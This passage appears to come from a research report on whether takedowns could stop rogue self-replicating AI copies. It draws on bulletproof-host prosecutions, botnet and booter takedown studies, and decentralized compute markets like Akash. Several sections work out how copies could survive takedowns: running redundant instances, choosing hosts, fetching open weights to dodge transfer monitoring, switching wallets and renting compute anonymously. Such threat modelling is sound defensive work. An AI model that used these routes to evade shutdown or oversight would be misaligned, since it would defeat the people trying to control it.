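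Exposure to the police may be the greatest danger. MaxiDed's customers had no sign of the wiretap during the two years it ran. When police acted, they obtained orders, payments, support messages and the address of every rented server. An AI copy among those customers could have run undisturbed for most of that time, but investigators would then have known where to look for it and for any other copies on the same account.

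No one seems to have measured how often hosts voluntarily inform on their customers. A host facing prosecution has an obvious reason to do so, and information about a rogue AI might be valuable to prosecutors. Some hosts might also refuse to serve a rogue AI for fear of attention, but their stated rules are a poor guide to what they will host. Virtualine told customers it banned "child contents", yet prosecutors say it knowingly kept hosting a forum that sold sexual images of minors, despite notices from police in three countries.

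## Case records of action against bulletproof hosts

Police can physically shut down a bulletproof host only in countries that allow them to enter its premises. Elsewhere, governments have relied on sanctions, criminal charges and court orders over domain names, and Australia has hacked into criminals' servers. These methods differ widely in how long they take and how much of the host's operation survives.

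### Raiding the data center

CyberBunker is one of the few bulletproof hosts that police have permanently closed. In 2013, a Dutchman named Herman Johan Xennt bought its bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach and rented out servers there. The customers included Wall Street Market, a large online drug market. German police investigated for nearly five years before hundreds of officers searched the site on 26 September 2019, arrested seven people and seized hundreds of servers.

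Closing the site proved easier than convicting its operators of aiding their customers' crimes. Prosecutors linked about 249,000 crimes to the servers and charged the operators with aiding them. In December 2021, a court in Trier convicted all eight defendants of taking part in a criminal organization and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months in prison. But it acquitted them of aiding the individual crimes because it found no proof that the defendants had known enough about those crimes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the verdict in 2023.

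The raid did not clean up the computers that CyberBunker's customers had hacked. In 2020, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, listened on the host's old addresses for two weeks and found infected machines still trying to contact control servers that no longer existed. An AI worm that ran its model on a few rented chips would probably leave infected machines behind in a similar way if police seized the chips.

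### Sanctions on hosts in Russia

Sanctions freeze a company's assets in the country that imposes them and forbid people there to do business with it. American sanctions also cover any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Sanctions can scare away suppliers, banks and customers too.

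The sanctions on Zservers came more than two years after the first evidence against it. In 2022, Canadian police raided the home of a LockBit affiliate and found that the affiliate was using Zservers' services, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That year, hackers also stole customer data from the Australian health insurer Medibank, and Zservers helped them host and spread it. The ASD's *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack* (2025) describes the February 2025 sanctions on Zservers as Australia's first cyber sanctions on a business. The UK also sanctioned XHOST, Zservers' British front company, and six employees.

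A few days later, Dutch police raided one of Zservers' facilities in Amsterdam, ending a year-long investigation, according to ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement*. Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that they seized 127 servers. Zservers was based in Siberia, but it lost this equipment because it had placed it in a country that enforces its laws. The Dutch police could not arrest its staff or seize any machines in Russia.

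Russian authorities had already arrested people from Aeza Group, a host in St. Petersburg, when the United States sanctioned the company in July 2025. A Moscow court ordered the detention of three people from the company that April, according to The Insider's *U.S. sanctions AEZA Group for supporting pro-Kremlin disinformation network Doppelgänger*. The US Treasury says Russian police arrested two of Aeza's owners for their involvement with Blacksprut, a drug market on Aeza's servers. Each owned a third of the company, and the owner of the remaining third was running it in their absence.

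After the American listing, Aeza moved infrastructure through front companies such as Hypercore to avoid the restrictions, according to officials cited in Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the United States named Hypercore on 19 November 2025. That was about 20 weeks after the first listing. The Qurium Media Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit that investigates online disinformation, told VSquare that infrastructure usually moves to new legal entities within days of American sanctions. If a host needs one week to move and governments need 20 to name the new company, the host spends 95% of its time under unlisted names.

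Sanctions also bind only the people and companies of the governments that impose them. The UK sanctioned Aeza's parent company in November, more than four months after the United States did. When VSquare published its article, the European Union had not sanctioned Aeza, which could still operate there. Qurium said that a German company, Aurologic, was among the firms supplying Aeza's connections.

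The November 2025 sanctions on Media Land also covered three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses, but Intel 471's domain counts show that Media Land was still operating in June 2026.

### Stark Industries, from the first warning to the raid

Researchers have documented Stark Industries Solutions better than any other host that tried to get around sanctions. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered the company in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It resold the services of their main business, PQ.Hosting, under another name. Pro-Russian hackers soon used its servers to flood European websites with traffic, according to *One Step Ahead*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, which tracked the network through public registries.

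| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | A new company, UFO Hosting, registers in Russia |
| 10–13 April | Stark's Russian address blocks begin moving to UFO Hosting |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe reports that the brothers are on a leaked draft of the EU's next sanctions list |
| 13 May | A new Moldovan entity, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the European address registry |
| 16 May | Stark's network number now belongs to PQ Hosting Plus |
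| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and both brothers |
| 29 May | PQ.Hosting announces that it is now THE.Hosting, and address blocks start moving to a Dutch company, WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network number |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two men and seize more than 800 servers |

The leak gave the brothers 12 days' warning of the listing, but the first transfers came about 40 days before it. Recorded Future concludes that the brothers probably expected the sanctions as early as April.

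Moving a hosting business in this way requires little physical work. A host with its own registry account holds its IP addresses as entries in a database run by RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe. The host can assign those entries to another company while the servers stay in the same racks. Customers may notice only a new name on the bill. WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment firm, but the job search on its website did not work.

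Three security companies publicly documented the transfer, according to webhosting.today (2026). The EU missed Stark's other connection to the internet, a Dutch provider called MIRhosting, which KrebsOnSecurity had identified a year before the listing (*Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions*, 2025). By September 2025, MIRhosting was the only company connecting WorkTitans to the rest of the internet, so a single order to this EU-based firm could have disconnected the whole Dutch operation.

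KrebsOnSecurity says the EU sanctioned PQ.Hosting along with the brothers. Recorded Future says the EU mentioned the company several times but did not list it, and calls this a possible "critical gap". Recorded Future's version is probably right, because it reproduces the entries. The gap may matter less than it seems, since EU asset freezes generally extend to companies that a listed person owns or controls. Whether or not PQ.Hosting was listed, transferring the business to somebody else's company was useful to the brothers.

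In the week of Denmark's local elections in November 2025, pro-Russian attackers used the WorkTitans and MIRhosting networks more than any others against Danish government bodies, according to data that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reviewed. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that six months later the Dutch financial crime agency searched three businesses and two data centers and arrested Youssef Zinad and Andrey Nesterenko, who together controlled WorkTitans. Nesterenko also operated MIRhosting. THE.Hosting then told customers that the data on their servers was permanently lost. The raid could not reach the infrastructure that had moved to UFO Hosting in Russia.

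The authorities accuse the two men of making resources available to sanctioned parties. The Record says one suspect was the director and indirect owner of the first company, and the other's company supplied its connectivity. Nesterenko denies supporting cybercrime and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions. That may be true of the hardware, but Recorded Future's registry records show address blocks moving to WorkTitans starting nine days after the sanctions listing. MIRhosting said it had received no complaints about attacks on Denmark and that service to its other customers was unaffected. The investigation was still open when The Next Web published *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

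The choice of charge suggests that sanctions can be useful even when they fail at first. The EU listing had little effect on Stark for a year, but it gave Dutch investigators a law to enforce against its suppliers. Prosecutors in a sanctions case have to show that the accused supplied a listed person or company. Contracts, payments and registry records often make this easier to prove than what the operators knew about each customer's crimes, which prosecutors had to show in the CyberBunker trial.

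### Charges without arrests

In July 2026, prosecutors in Ohio unsealed an indictment of Media Land, its sister company ML.Cloud and three Russians, including Alexander Volosovik. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* alleges that criminal groups used the two hosts to target 42 victims in 21 states, who lost more than $62 million. The charges, which no court has tested, include conspiracy to commit computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

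Officials had been investigating the case since 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Russian trio indicted for allegedly running bulletproof hosting providers that spurred cybercrime*. A grand jury returned the indictment in December 2024, and it stayed sealed for 19 months. Prosecutors often keep charges sealed in the hope that suspects will visit a country that would arrest them, although these three could already tell from the November 2025 sanctions that the United States was after them.

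Сизов (2026), in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*, considers arrests unlikely because Russia protects its citizens from extradition. But police have caught prominent suspects who traveled to countries that have agreements with the United States. An indictment can therefore confine people to Russia and a few other places for years, though it does little to interrupt a business they can run from home.

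Some of Media Land's equipment was easier to reach than its owners. According to the US Department of Justice, the host also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. The department's announcement, *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, reports no seizures, but it mentions a reward of up to $10 million for information about the defendants' cyber activities, their associates with links to foreign governments, or governments' use of the two hosts. The European Union imposed its own sanctions in the week the indictment was unsealed, almost eight months after the American ones.

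### Seizing a domain name

The FBI seized Virtualine's website address, virtualine.net, on 27 October 2026. An American company, Verisign, maintains the central directory of .net addresses, so a US court order can redirect one wherever its owner lives. Visitors to Virtualine's site now see a seizure notice.

Markovic (2026), in *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals*, reports that police in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain helped with the investigation. But Martin points out that the Justice Department named no operators and announced no criminal charges.

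At least one customer remained online. Virtualine had received notices since January 2026 about the forum that sold sexual images of minors, and had helped to create a second website for it. On the day of the seizure, the U.S. Department of Justice said that Virtualine "hosts this new website to this day".

A domain name helps new customers find the host and existing ones log in to pay, but the rented servers have their own addresses and do not depend on it. TRM Labs, quoted by Kapko, cautioned that the seizure of Virtualine's domain did not by itself establish that the operator had stopped working or that customers had lost their servers. CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) reports that Virtualine also lost most of its servers. If so, the operation did much more damage than the official American account suggests, but neither the Justice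 Department nor TRM reported such a loss.

The host can also register another domain for a few dollars through a registry that American courts do not control. Virtualine already used at least five other names. It may still lose business because of the seizure, since customers have to work out whether a new site belongs to the same operator, an impostor or the police.

### Speed, reach and durability

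| Tool | Time it took | Reach into an uncooperative state | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | Nearly five years for CyberBunker, one year for Zservers' Amsterdam servers | None | The seized machines stayed off |
| Sanctions | More than two years from the first evidence against Zservers | Only through foreign suppliers and banks | Stark and Aeza moved assets to other companies |
| Indictment | At least five years to charge Media Land's operators, seven to announce it | Suspects risk arrest if they travel | The operators remain wanted |
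| Domain seizure | Nine months from the first notices about the forum on Virtualine | Wherever the operator lives, if the domain's registry cooperates | The host lost one address |

Governments can hack servers in Russia without Russian permission. Powell's *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks* describes an operation in which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners collected intelligence from a Russian criminal network and then disrupted its servers. Such operations are secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how long one took to prepare or how quickly the target recovered. A host with backups might rebuild within days. The government responsible also risks the other state treating the intrusion as an attack.

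Raids did the most lasting damage. They were possible because many hosts keep equipment in countries that enforce their laws. Zservers and Stark both lost servers in the Netherlands. Western Europe offers good connections, plenty of data centers and IP addresses that attract less suspicion. A host that kept everything in Russia would be safer from seizure, but other networks could block it more easily and it might have fewer customers.

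The preparation times in the table also overstate how long an emergency shutdown would take. Investigators often leave a host running while they gather evidence, as Dutch police did while wiretapping MaxiDed for two years. They also need time to identify owners and satisfy a court. Switching off one dangerous server in a cooperative country could take hours if its owner or upstream provider agreed to help. If the server were in Russia, foreign investigators would still lack local cooperation, however urgent the case.

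### Biases in the records

Court records cover only the hosts that investigators could identify and prosecute, so they make enforcement look more successful than it is. Suppose there are 50 bulletproof hosts, police build cases against 10, and 8 of those close. The records would show a success rate of 80%, although only 16% of all hosts had closed. The records also tend to end at the verdict, and the judges in Trier had no reason to find out where CyberBunker's customers went next.

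Official announcements are also biased. Agencies report what they can count on the day of the action, such as 127 servers or two arrests, and rarely publish a follow-up on whether the host recovered.

Security companies tend to err in the other direction. They track hosts that are still running and publish what they find, but a host that closes quietly is less newsworthy. Many of these companies also sell protection against the hosts that survive. Newell's *Insights into the Persistence and Resilience of Bulletproof Hosting* retells the Stark case largely from Recorded Future's findings and promotes a blocking service from the security firm Centripetal. It reports that outside threat feeds covered 2.89% of Stark's addresses, while Centripetal's own feeds covered all of them. But those addresses come from only five blocks, and the retelling does not independently confirm Recorded Future's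 findings.

How effective action against a host appears also depends on when it is assessed. Recorded Future followed Stark's network through the summer of 2025 and judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", a conclusion its evidence supported. Less than a year later, the Dutch operation had lost more than 800 servers and both men behind it were under arrest. Recorded Future had also tracked where addresses and network numbers went, which shows that the business formally survived. It did not measure how many customers left, how much the host earned or whether its suppliers raised their prices. Those losses could be large even when every address block reappears under a new name.

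How much crime falls after such actions is a separate question, which needs measurements from before and after.

### What the cases mean for AI copies

The sanctions would have done little to stop a copy hosted at Stark. Its server could have kept running for the 363 days between the EU listing and the Dutch raid. If the copy saved a month's rent for a successor every 30 days, as in the earlier example, it could have paid for about 12 successors in that time.

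Copying is also much faster than law enforcement. In Palisade's tests, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the quickest case in the table took nine months. A copy would have had the 12 days between the leak about Stark and the listing to find another host and move there. Most of that time would go into finding a machine with suitable chips and an owner willing to rent it out, because sending the files takes minutes or hours.

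However, speed helps a copy only until its server goes down. Officers who enter a data center without warning can disconnect a machine in seconds, which stops a copy that has no other instance running. A backup file is not enough, because someone or something has to start it. The copy would need a second instance running elsewhere and would have to pay rent on both, which for two H100s at November prices comes to about $8,500 a month.

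With that precaution, a seizure would hurt a copy less than it hurts an ordinary customer. THE.Hosting's customers who had no backups lost data that nobody could replace. A copy's largest file, its weights, is identical in every instance, and an open-weight model's weights can also be downloaded. The copy could still lose its recent notes, its passwords and access to its money, unless it had shared them with the other instance. But if it shares them, police who seize one machine may find the means to locate the other or lock it out.

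Bulletproof hosts probably own few AI chips, so the cases are more informative about agents that rent their models. Such agents could keep spare instances at several hosts.

Such an agent would have to choose its hosts carefully. In the summer of 2025, a customer who wanted to spread the risk might have rented a server each from Stark Industries, PQ.Hosting and THE.Hosting. All three names belonged to the same business, and a single raid would have taken all three servers if they were in its Dutch data centers.

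## Before-and-after studies of takedowns

When a host or a criminal service closes, its customers may stop, wait or move elsewhere. To find out which, researchers count an activity such as spam before and after the takedown, and compare the later count with what they would have expected without the takedown. The result may be suppression, where the activity falls for a time, or eradication, where it stops and nobody restarts it.

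### How the studies work

The expected level usually comes from a regression on weekly counts:

*ln(expected count) = constant + trend × week + month effect + takedown effect*

*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, estimated an effect of −0.393 for an FBI operation in December 2018 against websites that sold online attacks. The estimate applies only to the weeks after the operation. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks in those weeks were about 32% below the expected level. Attacks had been growing by about 1% a week, so a count that stayed flat for ten weeks would have ended nearly 10% below expectations.

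Researchers measure displacement by looking for unexpected growth elsewhere. If the closed sites carried out 1,000 attacks a week and the remaining sites now carry out 600 more a week than expected from the trend, up to 60% of the activity has moved.

These studies can misjudge the effect of a takedown. Police often act just before Christmas, when the number of attacks changes anyway. Criminals may switch to a method that the researchers' sensors do not detect, so crime appears to fall. A study may also end before the activity recovers.

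Researchers can also choose the period after seeing the data. Collier and colleagues looked for stretches when attacks fell below the model's prediction, gave each its own effect in the model, and then matched them to news events. With about a dozen widely reported police actions and court cases in under three years, some matches could be coincidences, and the published significance levels make the effects look more certain than they are.

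### McColo

On 11 November 2008, McColo's two upstream providers disconnected it, and six major botnets lost their control servers (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). The hacked computers were still infected but no longer received orders to send spam. Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, while other reports of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%.

Much of this range probably depends on where people counted spam. Spamhaus suspected that the low figures came from places that measured spam after blocklists had stopped much of it. In Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, one filter rejected 900,000 emails to nonexistent addresses on some days before the disconnection, and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Anyone who counted only the email that got past such a filter would have missed this part of the fall.

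McColo briefly reconnected through another network, Telia, and its botnets began sending spam again. Telia cut it off within hours, but the operators found other servers. Two of the largest botnets, Srizbi and Rustock, were active again by the end of November, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008). Based on Google's figures, Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that total spam took about four months to return to its earlier level. Clayton's data end 13 days after the disconnection, too early to show this recovery.

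The disconnection did not touch the hacked computers or the people who ran them, so recovery required only new servers.

### Sites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as "booters" sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month, often to people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Researchers at Cambridge have tracked this market for years, using decoy machines that attackers try to misuse and the running attack counts that many booters publish.

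Collier and colleagues found that broad actions worked better than the seizure of a single site:

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seized Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | At least 10 weeks |

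Collier and colleagues also found displacement. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. From March 2019, the attack totals reported by the booters rose while the decoys recorded little growth. The researchers think attackers had moved to methods the decoys could not detect. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

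A much larger operation followed in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters. Police seized 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the December seizures cut attacks by 20% to 40% for no more than about six weeks, and that the May seizures had no clear effect.

The 20% to 40% figure is probably too high. The table converts the regression results into percentages and compares December 2022 with the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

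| Source of the counts | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Estimated fall, December 2022 | Estimated fall, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | No significant fall |
| Netscout, a security company (attack types typical of booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 18% |
| Booters' published totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | No significant fall |

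In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas without any police action. Vu and colleagues accept that their figures may be an upper bound that includes the effects of both the takedown and the holiday.

The seizures did more damage to individual booters than to the market. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but the new domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway, as two large booters that had survived both rounds kept growing at their usual pace and small new ones made up the difference.

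Operators also learned from the experience. The median time between registering a new domain and getting the site running again fell from eight hours in December to two hours in May. All 11 booters that police seized in May came back. The share of seized domains registered in the United States, where the FBI could reach them most easily, was also smaller in May.

Reducing demand may have a longer-lasting effect than takedowns. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google ads warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during that time, while attacks on American ones kept rising. The nearest equivalent for AI copies would be a warning to people who own chips that could run them, since the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter the copies.

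### Networks of infected machines

Botnets are the nearest precedent for self-spreading AI software, because many can infect new machines without human help. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tracked three malware operations after police and security companies acted against them in 2015. The operations moved to other infrastructure or continued despite the takedowns. The paper also cites a broader study by Edwards and colleagues, which found that most botnet takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks. Takedowns that included seizing equipment were the most effective over the long term.

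#### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and installed ransomware. The machines it infected passed commands to one another, so police could not stop it by seizing a central server. A machine that lost contact with the others tried a list of 1,000 backup domains that changed every week, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that helped with the takedown.

Defenders had to block both routes at once. After months of preparation, they took over the network on 30 May 2014 under US court orders, and infected machines began contacting servers the defenders controlled. *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reports that by July all or nearly all of the active machines were out of the criminals' control and the number of infected machines had fallen by 31%.

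Britain's National Crime Agency (2014) reported that the number of British internet addresses contacting the defenders' servers fell by two thirds. One machine can use several addresses, so this figure is not directly comparable with the American one.

Defenders can therefore take over a peer-to-peer network if its machines trust a list of contacts that the defenders can replace. But most of the machines were still infected in July, and a new version of the malware was already spreading. ZeroSecurity quotes a researcher who saw steady growth in the number of infected addresses. Evgeniy Bogachev, the man accused of leading the group, was last known to be living in Russia.

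#### Emotet

Emotet's operators infected computers through email and sold other criminals access to them. The malware depended on control servers, which police seized in January 2021. Police then used those servers to send infected machines an update that removed the malware on 25 April. The operation went further than the one against GameOver Zeus because it cleaned the machines without waiting for their owners to do so.

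Emotet returned that November, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet's operators still had their software and a willing partner, so they could start again without any of the old machines.

The new network grew slowly. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* counted about 130,000 infected machines between November 2021 and early March 2022, compared with more than 1.6 million before the seizure. The second figure covers several years, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the growth came after mid-January 2022, a year after the seizure.

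Emotet's operators may also have chosen to stay inactive for part of the gap. They had already gone quiet in the summer of 2019, for reasons that Boyarchuk (2023) describes as unexplained. Meanwhile, Spamhaus reported six months after the takedown that ransomware groups had adopted Emotet's technique of replying within stolen email conversations.

#### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, infected machines tried to contact 250 new domains for instructions. The attackers had to register only one, so the defenders had to block them all. A group of companies and researchers mostly managed this, even after a new version raised the number to 50,000 a day. By the spring of 2009, the attackers had lost control of most of the network.

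The worm went on spreading without them. According to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because few vulnerable computers were left. In the median country they then fell by 37% a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover. At the median rate, about 10,000 of those would still be infected ten years later.

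Countries with national clean-up programs did no better than others at removing Conficker. Some internet providers may have ignored it because it was no longer doing much harm, but infected machines were still open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses with GameOver Zeus infections also appeared in the Conficker data.

#### Mozi

Mozi shows how a network can last without operators. It infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, each of which stores the malware and passes it on. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update designed to shut it down. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found in *MoZombie* that an average of 12,501 infected devices were still active each day two years later. That is not far below the roughly 17,000 that another team counted in 2022, although the two teams used different methods.

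Half of the infections ended within about ten hours, and the average lasted two days. For the total to stay level, each infection had to produce a new one before it ended, or about one every two days. Nobody had updated the malware, and the newest weakness it exploited dated from 2022, but enough old devices were still online, and new ones kept appearing, for it to keep spreading.

In the Mozi network, 83 long-lived devices, 0.02% of the total, appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. Mohammed and colleagues think removing such devices could still seriously disrupt the network, but nobody has tried it.

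### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is a series of international police actions, coordinated by Europol since May 2024, against malware that criminals use to gain access to computers. In the first round, police took down more than 100 servers, seized about 2,000 domains and arrested four people. They took down about 300 servers in another round in May 2025 and more than 1,000 in one that November.

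These totals do not measure how much crime fell, and the available evidence on recovery is mostly individual sightings. Security researchers saw the malware Bumblebee again in October 2024, about five months after police first targeted it, and DanaBot in November 2025, about six months after its takedown. These gaps are not directly comparable to the six weeks in the booter study, because they measure the time until someone noticed a new version, while the six weeks was the time until attacks returned to their usual level. No comparable before-and-after study of Endgame seems to be public.

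Repeated takedowns are a sensible response to displacement because police can target the services that replace the ones they closed. However, the second round of takedowns in the booter market had less effect than the first, which gives some reason to doubt this approach.

### What carries over to AI copies

Cutting off an operator would do less against AI copies than it did against McColo's botnets. Those hacked computers stopped sending spam because they needed instructions from their operators, while a copy that runs its own weights can decide what to do next. The worm built by Guan and colleagues is a partial exception, since most of its copies would stop working without the few machines that ran the model, at least until they found another machine to run it.

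A network can survive without adapting, as Mozi did. Adaptation would mainly help copies recover faster. Booter operators cut their reopening time from eight hours to two in less than five months, and an AI system could presumably prepare spare accounts before its first takedown.

Copies of large models would be easier to remove in other respects. A booter's operator can replace a seized domain for a few dollars, and Conficker ran for free on computers whose owners didn't notice it. Hardware that can run a large model is expensive, so its owner has good reason to investigate if someone is using it without paying. Conficker's decline of 37% a year is therefore a poor guide to how long such copies would last, though a better one for small models on household devices, which owners rarely check.

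A takedown could force many copies to move at once, but watching for large transfers would only partly help defenders find them. A copy of an open-weight model can send just its instructions and notes to the new machine, then download the weights from a public site, as any legitimate user would.

The evidence shows that takedowns can suppress their targets for a few weeks to most of a year, but not that they can eradicate them. The GameOver Zeus takedown came closest to eradication, since the operators seem never to have regained the original network, but infected machines remained and a successor appeared. To eradicate AI copies, defenders would have to find every running copy and stop anyone from starting another. The second task looks impossible for a model that anyone can download.

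How long a takedown suppresses the population would depend heavily on how fast the surviving copies can multiply. If a takedown removes 90% of the copies and the rest double every three days, as in the earlier example of household devices, the population recovers in about ten days. If each copy instead has to save for 30 days to pay a successor's first month of rent, recovery takes about 100 days.

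## Observation of decentralized compute markets and self-funding agents

A copy that loses its machine in a takedown needs another quickly. Decentralized compute markets can provide an ordinary server within minutes, because software matches the customer with a machine's owner and handles the payment. Developers have also built agents that are meant to earn money and rent their own computers. But these markets have few of the chips that a large model needs, and most of the agents have depended on people to keep them running.

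### One rental on Akash

A customer on Akash Network needs a wallet, which is a pair of cryptographic keys that any program can generate. The customer also needs a balance in ACT, a credit worth about a dollar. People can buy ACT with a credit card on an Akash website or get it by destroying ("burning") AKT, the network's tradable token. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes what happens next:

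1. The customer posts an order to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The order lists the hardware the job needs and the highest price the customer will pay. The customer also deposits at least 5 ACT in escrow, an account that the network's software controls.
2. The order stays open for about five minutes. Owners of suitable machines usually bid within two minutes.
3. The customer accepts a bid, which creates a lease, and sends detailed instructions straight to the owner's machine. The program usually starts within a minute.
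4. The escrow account pays the owner about every six seconds.

In one of Akash's examples, the customer pays 0.01 ACT every six seconds, or $4,320 for 30 days. That is close to the November price of renting two H100s. At that rate, the minimum deposit would pay for 50 minutes.

The lease has no end date, so the customer keeps it running by adding money to the escrow account. The lease ends when the customer or the owner closes it, or when the money runs out. Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide* confirms that an owner can terminate a running job and that the customer then pays nothing more.

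If a machine's owner removed a copy, it could have a new machine in a few minutes, though it would still have to download its model. If the copy's only machine is off, something else has to place the new order. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) describes AkashGuard, an agent that could do this, which a team built at a hackathon in February 2026. It checks a customer's services every 30 seconds. If a service has failed and the agent is more than 70% confident of the diagnosis, it closes the lease, accepts a bid from another owner and waits until the replacement is running. The team designed it for ordinary services, but an agent on a cheap server could restart a model on an expensive one in the same way.

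A rogue copy that moves from one machine owner to another leaves a public trail, because the blockchain records which wallet rented from which owner and at what price. Investigators who linked a wallet to the copy could follow it to its next machine without a wiretap or search warrant. The copy could switch wallets, but to avoid being traced it would also have to hide the transfer of money between them.

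### Who can turn a customer away

The markets differ in how much control the company behind them keeps. Io.net, which groups processors from many suppliers, works much like an ordinary cloud company from the customer's side. Golem is closer to a direct exchange between strangers.

| | Akash | io.net | Golem |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a customer joins | Creates a wallet, or pays by card through a website | Opens an account with the company | Runs Golem's software and pays from a wallet |
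| Who can remove a job | The machine's owner | The machine's owner or the company | The machine's owner |
| What the company behind the network can do | Refuse customers on its website and propose new rules | Suspend the account | Release software with different default rules |

Akash's description of a rental mentions no identity check on customers. Customers can limit their orders to hardware owners whom an auditor has approved, but this vetting protects only the customers. Paying by credit card identifies the cardholder, and large exchanges that sell Akash's token, AKT, usually ask for identification. An agent that earned cryptocurrency directly could avoid both.

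Golem's developers have no customer account to close. However, a job on an owner's machine can by default connect only to approved internet addresses. A copy confined this way could run but would struggle to find customers unless the owner loosened the settings.

Akash's rules are also under human control, since holders of its AKT token vote on changes to the software. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports that they approved a new payment system in March 2026 with 99.7% of the vote. Daodu (2026) reports in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* that they later voted to move the whole network to the Solana blockchain. They could presumably also vote to refuse orders from listed wallets. Frequent changes would also be a problem for an agent that nobody maintains, because it would have to rewrite its payment code each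 time or lose its machine.

### Advertised and usable processors

In April 2024, the number of processors connected to io.net fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000 within days. People had registered nonexistent processors to collect rewards in the network's token, and the company had tightened its checks. Io.net attributed the fall to genuine owners who had not installed an update, so it is unclear how many of the 600,000 were fake. Still, the drop shows that a network's count of connected machines can be very inaccurate. In early 2026, io.net advertised more than 300,000 verified processors, but verification does not mean that a processor is available to rent or powerful enough for a large model.

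Akash publishes more detailed data. Its count of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, fell sharply in 2026:

| Source | Period | GPUs on Akash |
|---|---|---|
| Akash's own promotion | 2025 | More than 1,000, with 60% in use |
| TokenPost, summarizing the research firm Messari | January to March 2026 | 334 available, 84 in use |
| AMBCrypto, from a network dashboard | About May 2026 | 217 available |

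The first row comes from a list of milestones that Akash Network published. TokenPost puts utilization in early 2026 at 33.7%, although 84 out of 334 is 25%. AMBCrypto (2026) counted 61 active providers (owners who offer machines).

Much of the earlier supply came through programs paid for by Akash's community fund rather than from independent owners with spare capacity, and chips leave if the fund stops paying. Polkachu's *Prop 315* reproduces an early 2026 request by Overclock Labs, the company that develops Akash, for about $790,000 from the fund. The money would help keep 120 high-end chips, whose contracts were about to expire, on the network for another year. Overclock had brought more than 1,100 high-end GPUs to the network through earlier programs of this kind.

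Those 120 chips could hold about 60 copies of a 122-billion-parameter model, at two chips each, or about ten copies of a trillion-parameter model. Other customers were using the chips more than half the time, so the free capacity was smaller.

A large model would also attract attention. Akash earned $253,250 from leases in the first quarter of 2026, or about $84,000 a month. A copy renting sixteen H100s at November prices would pay $34,000 a month, equal to about 40% of that income. The typical customer is much smaller. There were 583 active leases on average, and customers opened 43,540 new ones over the 90 days, which gives

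*average lease = 583 × 90 / 43,540 ≈ 1.2 days*

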